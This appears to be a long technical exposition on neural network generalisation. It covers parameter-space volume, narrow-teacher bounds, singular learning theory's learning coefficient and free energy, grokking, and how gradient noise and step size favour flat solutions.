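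EleutherAI, a research group, tried to reproduce the pattern by measuring volume instead of complexity. Starting from a random network, its researchers moved the weights in random directions until the network's predictions changed by a set amount. They used the distances moved to estimate the volume of the region in which the predictions stay nearly the same. They varied the type of unit, the number of layers and the weight size, testing 100 random networks for each combination. If complicated functions fill less volume, the regions should shrink as the weights grow and as layers are added, but the researchers did not find this.

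In networks trained on modular addition, local volume generally fell during training, but it didn't predict which networks would learn. Networks using ReLU and those using GELU, a smoother activation function similar to ReLU, had similar local volumes, yet more of the GELU networks eventually generalised.

These results count against using local volume as a proxy for complexity. They don't contradict the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which counted every draw that produced a function, wherever its weights were, while EleutherAI measured the region around one setting of the weights at a time. In many dimensions, a local estimate also depends heavily on the few directions in which the region extends furthest, and random directions can miss those.

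### Narrow teachers

Counting weights can also give a guarantee about test error. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, assume that some network, the teacher, gives the correct label for every input. The student is a larger network that learns by guess-and-check. Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student's test error is below a chosen level e once the number of training examples exceeds

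(log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / e

The logarithms are natural, and the proof needs only a few steps.

1. On average, guess-and-check needs no more than 1/p draws, because a student that computes the teacher's function always fits the data.
2. The result is therefore almost certainly one of roughly 1/p candidates, and the candidates don't depend on the training data.
3. A candidate with test error above e fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − e)^N, which is less than exp(−eN).
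4. The chance that any of the 1/p candidates is bad and still fits is at most about exp(−eN)/p. This becomes small once N is well above log(1/p)/e.

The constants in the theorem allow for the fact that the number of draws is random.

In the example with 1,000 hidden units and a teacher with five, p is at least 2^-6,000, so log(1/p) is at most about 4,160. About 41,700 examples are then enough for a test error below 10% with 95% confidence, although the student has 101,000 weights. The same kind of bound would require about 2.8 million examples if it were based on all 404,000 of the student's bits, and about 14,000 for the teacher's own architecture. A wider student still needs more examples, because every spare unit needs an outgoing weight of zero. Doubling the hidden layer to 2,000 units raises the requirement to about 69,000.

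Extra width adds more constraints on the parameters in deeper networks. If two neighbouring hidden layers have 1,000 units each and the teacher's have ten, each of the ten copied units in the second layer must ignore 990 spare units in the first. Copying the teacher therefore fixes about 10,000 of the second layer's weights. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving every unit a scale factor as well as a bias reduces the number of fixed parameters to 2,100, because setting a unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off. Many practical networks have such scale factors as part of their normalisation.

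The guarantee applies to most of the volume as well as to the average draw. In the example with a five-unit teacher and 50,000 training examples, the settings with more than 10% test error would almost always make up less than 10^-60 of the volume that fits the data. This nearly proves the volume hypothesis's claim about volume, but only when a narrow teacher exists. That is a strong restriction, because a teacher with five hidden units and 100 inputs can respond to only five combinations of those inputs.

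Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, with a test error of about 30%, the bound would require a teacher with one-eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 weights. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, because ordinary training might fail to find it. They also extend the result to continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, but only if the training examples are at least a certain distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. For generic data, they find that this distance is close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound is no better than the one for stored bits.

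### Labels with errors

The theorem also assumes that the teacher's labels are all correct. If some labels are wrong, every student that fits the training data must memorise the errors. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) examines how much this damages a random student's predictions on other inputs.

This result is for networks whose connections and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. If each label is flipped independently with probability q, the random student disagrees with new, equally noisy labels about 2q(1 − q) of the time when there is enough data. With 10% noise, this is 18%, while a perfect predictor would disagree 10% of the time. We would get the same formula if the student's answers were the teacher's with a random 10% flipped, since an answer and a noisy label disagree when exactly one of them has been flipped. Measured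 against the correct labels, the student's error is about 10%, which equals the noise rate. If the label errors can depend on the input, the bound is weaker and allows up to about 28% disagreement at the same noise level.

Memorising wrong labels adds only limited error because listing them takes relatively few bits. If a fraction q of N examples are mislabelled, the list takes about N × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). With 10% noise this is 0.47 bits per example, or about 23,000 bits for 50,000 examples. Harel and colleagues construct a network that memorises the errors with approximately this many weights and combine it with the teacher. A random student's chance of fitting the data is still about 2^-23,000 at best, but far fewer bits have to be right than its weights contain, because its spare units can be switched off. The number of bits that have to be right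 grows with N, so more examples don't remove the extra error.

Harel and colleagues' result requires at least 16 layers and widths greater than N^(3/4), which is about 3,300 units for 50,000 examples, before including further factors. They accept that this may be impractical. The result still shows that a bias towards simple functions wouldn't make a random network ignore noise in the training labels. The noiseless function is simpler, but guess-and-check rejects it because it doesn't fit those labels.

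### A low λ without a simple function

Singular learning theory measures unused weights with the learning coefficient λ, and informal accounts often treat a low λ as a sign of a simple function. A critic of the theory objects that nothing in its mathematics guarantees this. The critic's example is a model with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If the only training example is x = 1 with output 1, the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. The constant is simpler, but it needs five weights whose product is 1. The function x⁴ needs one weight equal to 1 and at least one of the last five weights equal to 0, so that their product is 0. The critic concludes that x⁴ has the lower λ and that this model is biased towards complicated functions.

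The conclusion about preference is right, but λ is the same for both functions. If the loss measures the error over all inputs, each of the five coefficients contributes ½, so λ is 5/2 either way. The functions differ in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant at their most degenerate settings. Multiplicity affects only the logarithmic factor in the volume, but the effect can be large. If all 15 weights are uniform between −1 and 1, and each coefficient may be off by up to 0.01, a random draw gives ½x⁴ about 5,300 times as often as the constant ½.

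A simpler function can have a higher λ than a more complex one. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and output ax + b³. When the target is x, the loss near the minimum is quadratic in a and grows as b⁶ in b, so λ is ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. When the target is the constant 1, which is the simpler function, the loss near the minimum is quadratic in both weights, so λ is 1.

One defender of the theory agrees that such models exist but replies that λ is meant to measure how hard it is to make an almost correct parameter setting more precise within a particular model, not the length of a program. The two kinds of complexity are related, but a function with a short program can have a high λ if the model makes it hard to refine.

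Another defender considers the polynomial unrepresentative, because its parameters can change in the same ways everywhere without changing the function. For example, θ₂ and θ₃ can always move along a curve on which their product is constant. In a neural network, some of these changes are possible only for certain functions. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and its position can move along the straight section without changing the function. A graph with fewer kinks leaves more of these positions free.

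The kinks show how simplicity creates freedom in a network, but the polynomial also has freedoms that depend on the function. The weights that share a value of θ₂θ₃ form a curve, which becomes two crossing lines when the product is zero, giving the weights more freedom there than elsewhere. Most of the polynomial's freedoms of this kind are tied to the low powers of x, so the functions that leave those powers out get the extra volume.

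The critic accepts that simpler functions probably do have more freedom in neural networks, but argues that this fact about the parameter–function map, rather than the theory, explains generalisation. The first defender concedes that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. This concession seems right, whatever one thinks of the theory's reliance on very large samples. λ can help measure a function's volume, but one has to study the architecture to learn which functions have large volumes. The theorem on narrow teachers shows this for one meaning of "simple".

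### Which kind of simplicity

Other definitions of "simple" may not fit the networks as well. The Lempel–Ziv measure depends on the order of the inputs. For example, if the inputs are in numerical order, a function that returns the first of seven input bits outputs 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. In a scrambled order, the same outputs look random. The function's prior mass is the same in both cases, because the order in which the inputs are listed doesn't affect the network.

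Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for it and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. They do not consider Lempel–Ziv complexity fundamental, and they leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data. Because the measures agree, the bias is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them. But some functions with short descriptions, such as those a program computes with a loop, may still be hard for a network with a fixed number of layers to represent.

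Teney and colleagues noticed that different types of unit produce distinctive patterns that their complexity scores do not capture. They also noticed that matching an architecture's preferred complexity to the target's helps but is not enough. EleutherAI doubts that any single number can describe a network's preferences.

### Scattered regions

The parameter settings that compute a function usually form many separate regions of parameter space. In the network with 1,000 hidden units, the five units that copy the teacher can be any five, in any order, which gives about 10^15 arrangements. Counting them all raises the function's prior mass by a factor of about 2^50, a small correction to 2^-6,000.

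Reordering the units adds far more volume to a function that uses all 1,000 of them in different ways, because such a function has 1,000! arrangements, or about 2^8,500. If each arrangement fixes every weight, its total volume rises from 2^-404,000 to about 2^-395,500. This increase is still far too small to close the gap with the simple function.

A function's prior mass is the total over all the regions of parameter space that compute it. A hundred separate 1-by-1 squares have the same total area as one 10-by-10 square, so a random draw is equally likely to land in either. But a step of length 2 in any direction always leaves a small square, while from most points in the large square it stays inside. A function can therefore have a large prior mass even if small parameter changes break every network that computes it. The local λ and EleutherAI's volume estimates describe one region at a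 time and don't measure how many others there are.

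## How Bayesian learning weighs fit against effective dimension

Bayesian learning multiplies the prior density of each weight setting by the probability of the training examples under that setting. Its preference for large low-loss regions can be proved as a theorem, which also gives how much improvement in fit is needed to offset a given increase in effective dimension.

### From posterior mass to free energy

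Let n be the number of training examples and Lₙ(w) the average training loss at weights w, where the loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. The probability of the whole training set is then e^(−nLₙ(w)). If φ(w) is the prior density, the posterior mass of a region U is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U

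The local free energy of the region U is F(U) = −log Z(U). A region with lower free energy has more posterior mass, and lowering F by 1 multiplies the mass by about 2.7.

The volume law leads to a formula for F in a few steps. Suppose that the best setting in the region has loss L, and that the settings with excess loss of at most ε have prior volume cε^λ. Each setting with excess loss ε contributes e^(−nL) × e^(−nε), so adding up the whole region gives

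Z ≈ e^(−nL) × cΓ(λ+1) × n^(−λ)

where Γ(λ+1) is the factorial of λ, extended to fractions. Taking the negative logarithm turns the three factors into nL, a constant and λ log n. If the volume also has the logarithmic factor (−log ε)^(m−1), the integral picks it up at an excess loss of around 1/n, which multiplies Z by (log n)^(m−1). The result is

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

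This derivation takes a shortcut by treating the training loss as if it were the average loss over the whole data distribution. The training loss fluctuates from sample to sample, and most of Watanabe's proof deals with controlling these fluctuations near degenerate solutions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out the assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and some setting of the weights must reproduce that distribution exactly (the realisable case). The weights must lie in a bounded range where the prior density is smooth and positive. The average loss must equal a power series around every point, which the kinks in ReLU units can prevent. Finally, the noise in comparing a weight setting with the true distribution must fade as the setting comes closer to reproducing that distribution.

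If the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ is d/2 and each weight adds a penalty of ½ log n. With 50,000 examples, this is 5.4 nats, or 7.8 bits. Bayesian learning therefore favours an extra effective dimension only if it lowers the average loss by more than 5.4/50,000, or about 0.0001.

Between two solutions that fit equally well, lowering λ by 1 multiplies the posterior mass by about n, apart from the prefactors. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* accepts that, under the theory's assumptions, the points with the lowest λ dominate the posterior as the data grow without limit. If the λ values tie, the points with the highest multiplicity dominate. In the 15-weight polynomial model, x⁴ and the constant function have the same λ, but the multiplicity of x⁴ is higher by 4. With 50,000 examples, the log log n term multiplies the posterior mass of x⁴ relative to the constant function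 by (log n)⁴, or about 14,000.

### Expected error on new examples

The same coefficient, λ, gives the expected error on new data. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all weight settings, weighted by the posterior. Let G be the KL divergence from the true distribution to this averaged prediction, which is the learner's extra loss on new examples compared with predicting from the true distribution itself. As Levine states the theorem, in the realisable case the expected value of G is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

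Adding one more example raises the free energy of the whole parameter space by the loss of the Bayesian prediction on that example. On average, this increase is the unavoidable loss plus G. The λ log n term in the free energy grows by λ log(n+1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n, so G must be about λ/n.

For the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 images, a λ of half the number of weights would give an expected excess loss of 16.5. Giving each of the ten classes the same probability gives a loss of only 2.3, so the formula would be useless. With λ = 500, the expected excess loss would be 0.01. Singular learning theory shows how a Bayesian learner with many weights could generalise well, but it doesn't show that a particular network has a low λ on a particular task. The formula also applies to the average over the posterior, and one trained network could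 do worse.

### When more data favours the more complex solution

Suppose that solution A has λ = 60 and no excess loss, while solution B has λ = 30 and an excess loss of 0.01 per example. B then has a penalty of 0.01n for its worse fit, and A has an extra penalty of 30 log n for its higher λ.

| Examples | Cost of B's worse fit | Cost of A's extra dimension | Net advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
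| 1,000 | 10 | 207 | 197 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 240 | 210 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | 176 |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | −655 |

At 10,000 examples, B's region has about 10⁷⁶ times the posterior mass of A's. Beyond about 31,000 examples A has more, and the switch is abrupt: about 1,500 additional examples take the odds from a thousand to one for B to a thousand to one for A. (In an actual training set B's excess loss would fluctuate around 0.01, so the switching point would vary.)

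More data can therefore favour the more complex solution. The penalty for poor fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for dimension grows only with log n, so a Bayesian learner favours a simpler solution that fits worse only until n is large enough for the difference in fit to outweigh the difference in dimension. A solution with lower λ remains favoured as n grows only if it fits as well as the more complex one.

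Even for an ideal Bayesian learner, the posterior can also be slow to move to the region that predicts better. If the λ/n rule holds within each region, A's expected excess loss on a new example is 60/n and B's is 0.01 + 30/n. These are equal at 3,000 examples. At 10,000 examples A would do better, with 0.006 against 0.013, yet almost all the posterior mass is still on B. This is because free energy adds up the prediction losses over the whole training set, including the early examples, where A did worse.

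The remainder also affects when the switch comes. Suppose the prior is uniform over a box with sides of length 1, the loss has the same curvature h along every curved direction (120 for A and 60 for B), and the loss is constant along the other directions. The exact penalty for each curved direction is then ½ log(nh/2π) instead of ½ log n. The switch comes at about 25,000 examples with h = 1 and at about 40,000 with h = 100, although the effective dimensions are the same in both cases.

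### Grokking

Grokking, in which a network generalises suddenly long after it has memorised its training examples, resembles a switch of this kind, but it happens on a fixed training set, so n doesn't change. Training time can't be substituted for n, because a Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data.

The usual form of the theorem also doesn't explain why memorising should lose on grounds of dimension. A memorising solution predicts new examples badly, so with more examples the term nL would eliminate it whatever its λ. With the training set fixed, the memorising and generalising solutions both have a training loss near zero, and λ can separate them if it is measured from that loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) takes this approach. In this account, λ determines which solution is statistically preferable,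 and training dynamics determine when the network moves to it.

#### Closed formulas for a small network

Cullen and colleagues study addition modulo a prime p. The input has 2p entries, with a 1 marking each of the two numbers. There are K hidden units, each of which squares its incoming sum, and p outputs. Each unit therefore has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the function unchanged, which leaves 3p − 1 ways for a unit to change it. If the units have no other redundancy, and the network is not so wide that it can produce every function of this type, then

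λ = K(3p − 1)/2

This formula applies to a generalising solution. For a memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values while the outgoing weights fit the labels. Under this assumption, they find that λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

These formulas do not support the claim that generalising solutions have the lower λ. In the main experiment, p was 53 and K was 1,024. The generalising formula gives 80,896, just under half the number of weights, while the memorising range runs from about 2,780 to 27,136. Cullen and colleagues allow that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units, in which case that smaller number replaces K. The generalising value would fall below the top of the memorising range with 343 or fewer units, and below the bottom with 35 or fewer. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising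 formula holds the incoming weights fixed and the generalising formula lets them vary.

The generalising formula has a further problem at this size. It counts 161,792 independent directions, but the complete addition table has only 148,877 output values, and at an exact fit the squared error can't curve in more directions than there are output values. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a generic reference value and say that trained networks may have a lower λ.

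#### What happened during training

The experiments are more persuasive than the formulas. In networks that had finished training, the estimated λ grew linearly with p at several fixed widths, and with width at several fixed values of p. The growth with width is surprising, because networks of every width generalised. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network isn't just a small solution plus spare units. But on the same task, Panickssery and Vaintrob had found nearly equal estimates in networks with different numbers of copies of the general method. The counting argument is also a reason to think spare units need not raise the effective dimension, although it only shows that solutions with idle units exist, and gradient descent may not find them.

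Cullen and colleagues then tracked λ during training, averaging over 100 random starts. The training loss fell sharply almost at once, while validation accuracy (accuracy on examples held back from training) stayed poor for a long time. The estimated λ, calculated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy climbed sharply.

They also estimated the trace of the Hessian. The trace and λ moved closely together through the transition, and both peaked before the network generalised. After accuracy levelled off, λ kept falling until it plateaued, but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered.

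In the rounding experiments, the estimate of λ might have been tracking curvature alone. Here it fell as the total curvature (the trace) increased, so it must also measure something else. The result also suggests that simpler solutions are not always more robust. By the formula for random noise, small random changes to the weights raise the loss more in a network with a higher trace, even though its estimated effective dimension has fallen.

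The transition is harder to interpret because λ and the trace carried the same information during it. A fall in λ that accompanies generalisation is consistent with a move to a region with more volume, but it doesn't show that volume caused the move. Cullen and colleagues leave open how closely SGD follows the Bayesian posterior.

### The dispute over finite data

The free energy formula is useful for large networks only if λ log n outweighs differences in the remainder at realistic dataset sizes. Researchers argued about this in the comments on a LessWrong post, which the news aggregator PulseAugur summarises in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. One reader had suggested that singular learning theory already explains why SGD generalises, since simple functions need fewer weights to be exact, fill more volume and are easier to find.

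Kaarel Hänni, who works with Vaintrob on the theory of Bayesian neural networks, thought most of this account should be dropped. The theory studies what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity, but an overparameterised network has few examples relative to its parameters. Generalisation also means guessing correctly after seeing only a little data. He also doubted that the weight settings for one function usually form a small region around a single point, which is what a local λ describes.

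A researcher who works on the theory replied that it was misleading to call it a theory of the infinite limit. The average loss over all possible data is an idealisation, but much of the theory is about the gap between that average and the training loss on a finite sample. The expansion in n should become more accurate as n grows, and at any given n the smaller terms could matter more. The researcher said the same is true of approximations that scientists use successfully throughout physics and statistics, and that only experiments can establish where they work.

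Hänni then narrowed the question to whether, among all the functions that fit the data perfectly, differences in posterior mass come mainly from the leading terms or from the terms the expansion treats as small. He guessed that networks begin to generalise correctly with meaningfully less data than it takes for the leading terms to dominate. He held this view strongly for infinitely wide networks and fairly strongly for mildly overparameterised ones. He also disagreed that experiments were the only way to find out, since one can estimate the neglected terms or work out particular cases exactly. He suspected that practical estimates of λ might be far from the true value.

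A calculation shows why he could be right. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 30 in λ contributes 30 log n, or about 325. In a network with a million curved directions, a region 0.033% wider in each of them gains the same amount through the remainder. By Watanabe's theorem, the remainder stays bounded as n grows for a fixed network, but it can still be arbitrarily large in a network with many weights. This doesn't prove that the remainder determines which solution is favoured in practice, because two solutions might share most of their structure, in which case much of the remainder would cancel.

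The reply is a reasonable research plan, because experiments could settle whether an estimate of λ predicts posterior mass at a given n. Until someone runs them, it is an incomplete defence of the formula for overparameterised networks. Vaintrob's 128-unit tanh network is a reason for caution, because its volume seems to reach the limiting law only at tolerances far below those in ordinary training.

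If Hänni is right, the link between volume and Bayesian preference still holds. The integral for Z(U) is exact for any number of examples, and only its expansion into nL, λ log n and smaller terms is approximate. Under a simple power law, most of a region's posterior mass lies at an excess loss near λ/n, so the relevant volume is the one at roughly that tolerance.

Hänni's preferred version of Bayesian learning removes λ. Suppose the correct outputs are 1 or −1, and the learner keeps every network whose outputs on the training inputs are within a fixed distance of the correct ones, and weights those networks only by the prior. Every network it keeps counts as a perfect fit. Around a typical one, the loss is constant in all directions, so the volume doesn't shrink with the tolerance and the exponent is zero. The learner can still favour one function over another because their prior masses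 differ.

Hänni and Vaintrob have since worked on this case. Hänni's talk *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* presents their result for Bayesian learning in networks with any degree of overparameterisation. If a small circuit computes the target function, the learner needs only a small amount of training data to reach good test accuracy. A reader asked whether this applies to determining if the number of ones among 1,000 input bits is odd, which takes a circuit of about 2,000 gates. The answer was yes for Bayesian learning, and Hänni constructed a suitable network with a depth of only two.

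The result resembles the theorem on narrow teachers, with small circuits in place of narrow networks. Hänni said the argument doesn't use local geometry. The result has important caveats, including a condition on how the typical size of the random weights shrinks as the network gets wider. Hänni thinks simple functions probably don't have the advantage under the scaling that turns an infinitely wide network into a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution.

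## How gradient descent can reach low-dimensional solutions

Hänni and Vaintrob's result concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas SGD follows one path from one random starting point. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which that path could still lead to low-dimensional solutions. These mechanisms lower different quantities, and most don't act directly on volume or λ.

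### Why SGD is not a Bayesian sampler

Adding random noise of equal strength in every direction turns gradient descent into a sampler called Langevin dynamics. If it runs for long enough with small steps, its probability of being at a given parameter setting with loss L is proportional to e^(−L/T), where T is the strength of the noise. With the right T and a loss penalty that represents the prior, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior. The random batches in SGD add a different kind of noise.

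Batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, cite earlier measurements in which it was strongest in the directions where the loss curved most. They calculated the long-run effect of such noise in a model with two weights and found that the weights keep circulating around the final solution. Langevin dynamics has no such steady circulation, so SGD isn't equivalent to Langevin dynamics with a different noise level.

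Batch noise can also vanish. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to the network's error on that example, so a network that fits every example exactly has a gradient of zero on every batch. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that SGD would then stay at that solution forever. The slow drift that beren described, in which training spends time in each region in proportion to its volume, would stop as soon as the fit became exact.

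Training time is also limited. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material and measures how far the weights travel. In an ordinary random walk, ten times as many steps lead about 3.2 times as far. The paper's fitted exponents imply 2.1 times as far for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, and less than 1% farther for the image classifier ResNet18. Weights that move this slowly can't visit distant regions in proportion to their volumes, so where they end up still depends on where they started.

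*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) uses two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other, to model the effect of limited training time. The barrier between the valleys rises with distance along them. Noise can carry the weights across early in training, but later the barrier traps them, so which valley they end up in depends partly on when the crossings stop.

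### Basins of attraction

A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at that solution. The basin depends on the training method and can differ greatly in size from the low-loss region, which depends only on the loss.

Suppose a single weight lies between 0 and 10, and the loss has two minima separated by a ridge at 7. The left minimum has a low-loss region 0.01 wide at the bottom of a long slope, while the right one has a flat floor 1 wide between steep walls. Guess-and-check finds the right minimum about 99% of the time, but gradient descent from a uniformly random start finds the left one 70% of the time.

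Basins can also have very intricate shapes. In *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) trained a tanh network with four weights on eight random examples, using full-batch gradient descent with a very large learning rate of 2.5. The two hidden units usually ended up with either identical or exactly opposite weights. The starting points for these two outcomes were mixed together at every scale Ly and Gong examined. Halving the chance that a small error in the starting weights changes the outcome would require shrinking the error by almost 24 orders of magnitude.

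Reversing the signs of both weights of a tanh unit leaves its contribution to the output unchanged, so the two outcomes are equally simple. Even if the weights that training reaches are unpredictable, this may therefore have little effect on the function the network computes. Ly and Gong also note that performance stays near the optimum across training runs.

### Gradient noise

The loss L = ½(1 + y²)x², with weights x and y, shows how noise can move the weights between equally good solutions. Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, and the curvature in the x direction there is 1 + y², so the flattest minimum is at y = 0. Without noise, gradient descent with very small steps ends at a point that depends on where it starts. It ends at y ≈ 0.22 when it starts from x = 2 and y = 1, but at y ≈ 0.998 when it starts from x = 0.1 and y = 1.

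Noise in x keeps the weights slightly off the valley floor. Off the floor, the slope in y is yx², which pushes y towards 0 on both sides of the valley. Under Langevin dynamics the average of x² is T/(1 + y²), so the push continues as long as there is noise.

Langevin dynamics also adds noise to y, which spreads the weights along the valley. To find their long-run density over a bounded range of y, we integrate e^(−L/T) over x, and the result is proportional to (1 + y²)^(−1/2). The low-loss region at each y has a width of 2√(2ε/(1 + y²)), which is proportional to the same expression, so in this case the sampler follows volume exactly. The preference is mild. If y can range from −10 to 10, the weights spend 29% of the time in the tenth of the valley where y is between −1 and 1. (Over an unbounded range there is no equilibrium, because the total volume is infinite.)

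Yang and colleagues solved a model of the same form in which the noise is κ times weaker along the valley than across it. In their solution, the density at position y along the valley is proportional to (1 + y²)^(−κ/2). With κ = 10, y is between −1 and 1 for 98.5% of the time. Uneven noise can therefore favour flat solutions much more strongly than volume does.

When a valley has several steep directions, the pattern of the noise also determines which measure of curvature falls. If noise keeps the weights at a mean squared distance q from the minimum along a direction with curvature h, it raises the average loss by ½hq. The weights then drift along the valley towards lower h, and each direction contributes to this drift in proportion to its q.

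| Noise along a direction with curvature h | Mean squared distance q | Quantity that the drift lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Same strength in every direction | Proportional to 1/h | Sum of log h |
| Proportional to h | Same in every direction | Sum of h (the trace) |
| Proportional to h² | Proportional to h | Sum of h² |

Equal noise in all directions lowers the sum of log h, which lowers the product of the curvatures and so raises the volume. The other two kinds of noise can reduce the volume. Suppose a valley's two steep directions have curvatures of 100 and 1 at one end and 50 and 3 at the other, and the product and trace change steadily in between. Equal noise moves the weights to the first end, where the product is 100 instead of 150. Noise proportional to curvature moves them to the second, where the trace is 53 instead of 101. This agrees with Wei and Schwab's finding that SGD noise lowers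 the trace while equal noise lowers the determinant.

These drifts need not change λ. In the first example, λ is ½ everywhere along the valley. But with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, noise across the valley at w₁ = 0 pushes w₂ towards 0, where λ falls from ½ to ¼. Noise lowers λ when the flattest part of the valley is also more degenerate.

Noise can even lead training to a flatter solution with slightly higher loss. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, the valley floor sloped slightly. The solution with the lowest loss had a curvature of 8, while the flattest solutions had a curvature of 7 and a loss 0.004 higher. With little noise, training ended at the lowest-loss solution. Above a threshold noise level it ended at flatter ones, and with too much noise it diverged. The threshold depended on the learning rate multiplied by the variation between batches, so raising the learning rate had roughly the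 same effect as using smaller batches.

### Label noise

Another way to add noise is to randomly change the training labels at every step. Label noise doesn't vanish at an exact fit, which makes it easier to analyse than batch noise. At an exact fit with squared error, the loss curves most in the directions that change the outputs most, and label errors push the weights hardest in those same directions. The noise is therefore proportional to the curvature, and the drift lowers the trace of the Hessian. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) derives this as a drift down the Laplacian of the loss, which equals the trace.

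The drift is slow. Its size per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so dividing the learning rate by ten makes each step's drift a hundred times smaller.

A lower trace doesn't necessarily mean a simpler function. In the two-weight ReLU network where the product of the weights must be 1, label noise moves the weights from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1). The trace falls from about 100 to 2, but the function and λ stay the same.

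In other networks the function does change. For example, suppose the output is v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a correct output of 4. Every solution satisfies v₁² + 2v₂² = 4. The trace is 4v₁² + 16v₂², which ranges from 16 when v₂ = 0 to 32 when v₁ = 0. Label noise therefore leads to the function that ignores the second input. This function is simpler in that it uses fewer inputs, although λ is ½ at every solution.

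HaoChen and colleagues proved a similar result for a network of this kind with many inputs, only a few of which affect the correct output. Even from very large starting weights, SGD with label noise finds those few inputs, given enough examples and a suitable schedule of learning rates. Gradient descent without noise overfits by using many of the inputs.

Langevin dynamics fails on the same problem. When the correct output is always zero and there are at most a third as many examples as weights, its long-run density usually has an infinite total, because too much of the low-loss volume lies at very large weights. Unless a box or prior confined the weights, moving towards the largest low-loss volume would lead away from the right answer. HaoChen and colleagues also trained VGG19, an image classifier, with large batches. Adding label noise improved its validation error by about 15%, compared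 with about 2% for the best-tuned Gaussian noise. They conclude that noise that depends on the weights pushes training towards weights where the noise is weaker.

Other theoretical results connect a lower trace with low rank. According to *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), label noise leads a deep linear network to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Minimising this norm tends to favour low rank. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that in a class of two-layer networks, all hidden units converge to the same incoming weights, so the network effectively has a single feature.

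This is good evidence that lowering the trace can produce simple functions in particular architectures, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't usually randomise labels. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) found sparser solutions by adding label noise for the first thousand steps and then removing it, but warns that too much noise can slow training or prevent it from converging.

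### Step size and the edge of stability

Gradient descent can drift towards lower curvature without any random noise. With a learning rate of η, it overshoots and can't settle where the largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. For η = 0.1, this limit is 20, so in the valley of ½(1 + y²)x², gradient descent can settle only where y is between about −4.4 and 4.4.

Suppose that it starts at x = 0.01 and y = 5, where the curvature across the valley is 26.

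1. Each step multiplies x by about −1.6, so x jumps from side to side in growing swings.
2. The swings push y towards 0, just as random noise would.
3. After 12 steps the curvature has fallen below 20, and the swings begin to shrink.
4. The weights settle at y ≈ 3.16, where the curvature is about 11.

Gradient descent stops there, although flatter solutions exist. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) describes the same contrast between large steps, which lead to a minimum that is flat enough for the learning rate, and persistent noise, which continues to the flattest one. The learning rate rules out only minima that are too sharp for it, so a run that starts at y = 4 changes very little.

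In real networks, the largest eigenvalue often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers near that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. When the eigenvalue exceeds the limit, the swings grow and push it back down. A central flow is an equation for the average path through these swings. It adds a correction to ordinary downhill motion that is just strong enough to keep the largest eigenvalue from rising past the limit.

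This mechanism controls only the largest eigenvalues, which may be only weakly related to volume. Suppose one solution has a curvature of 25 in one direction and 0.01 in 999 others, while another has a curvature of 19 in all 1,000. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the second solution but not at the first, even though the first has more than 10^1,600 times the volume.

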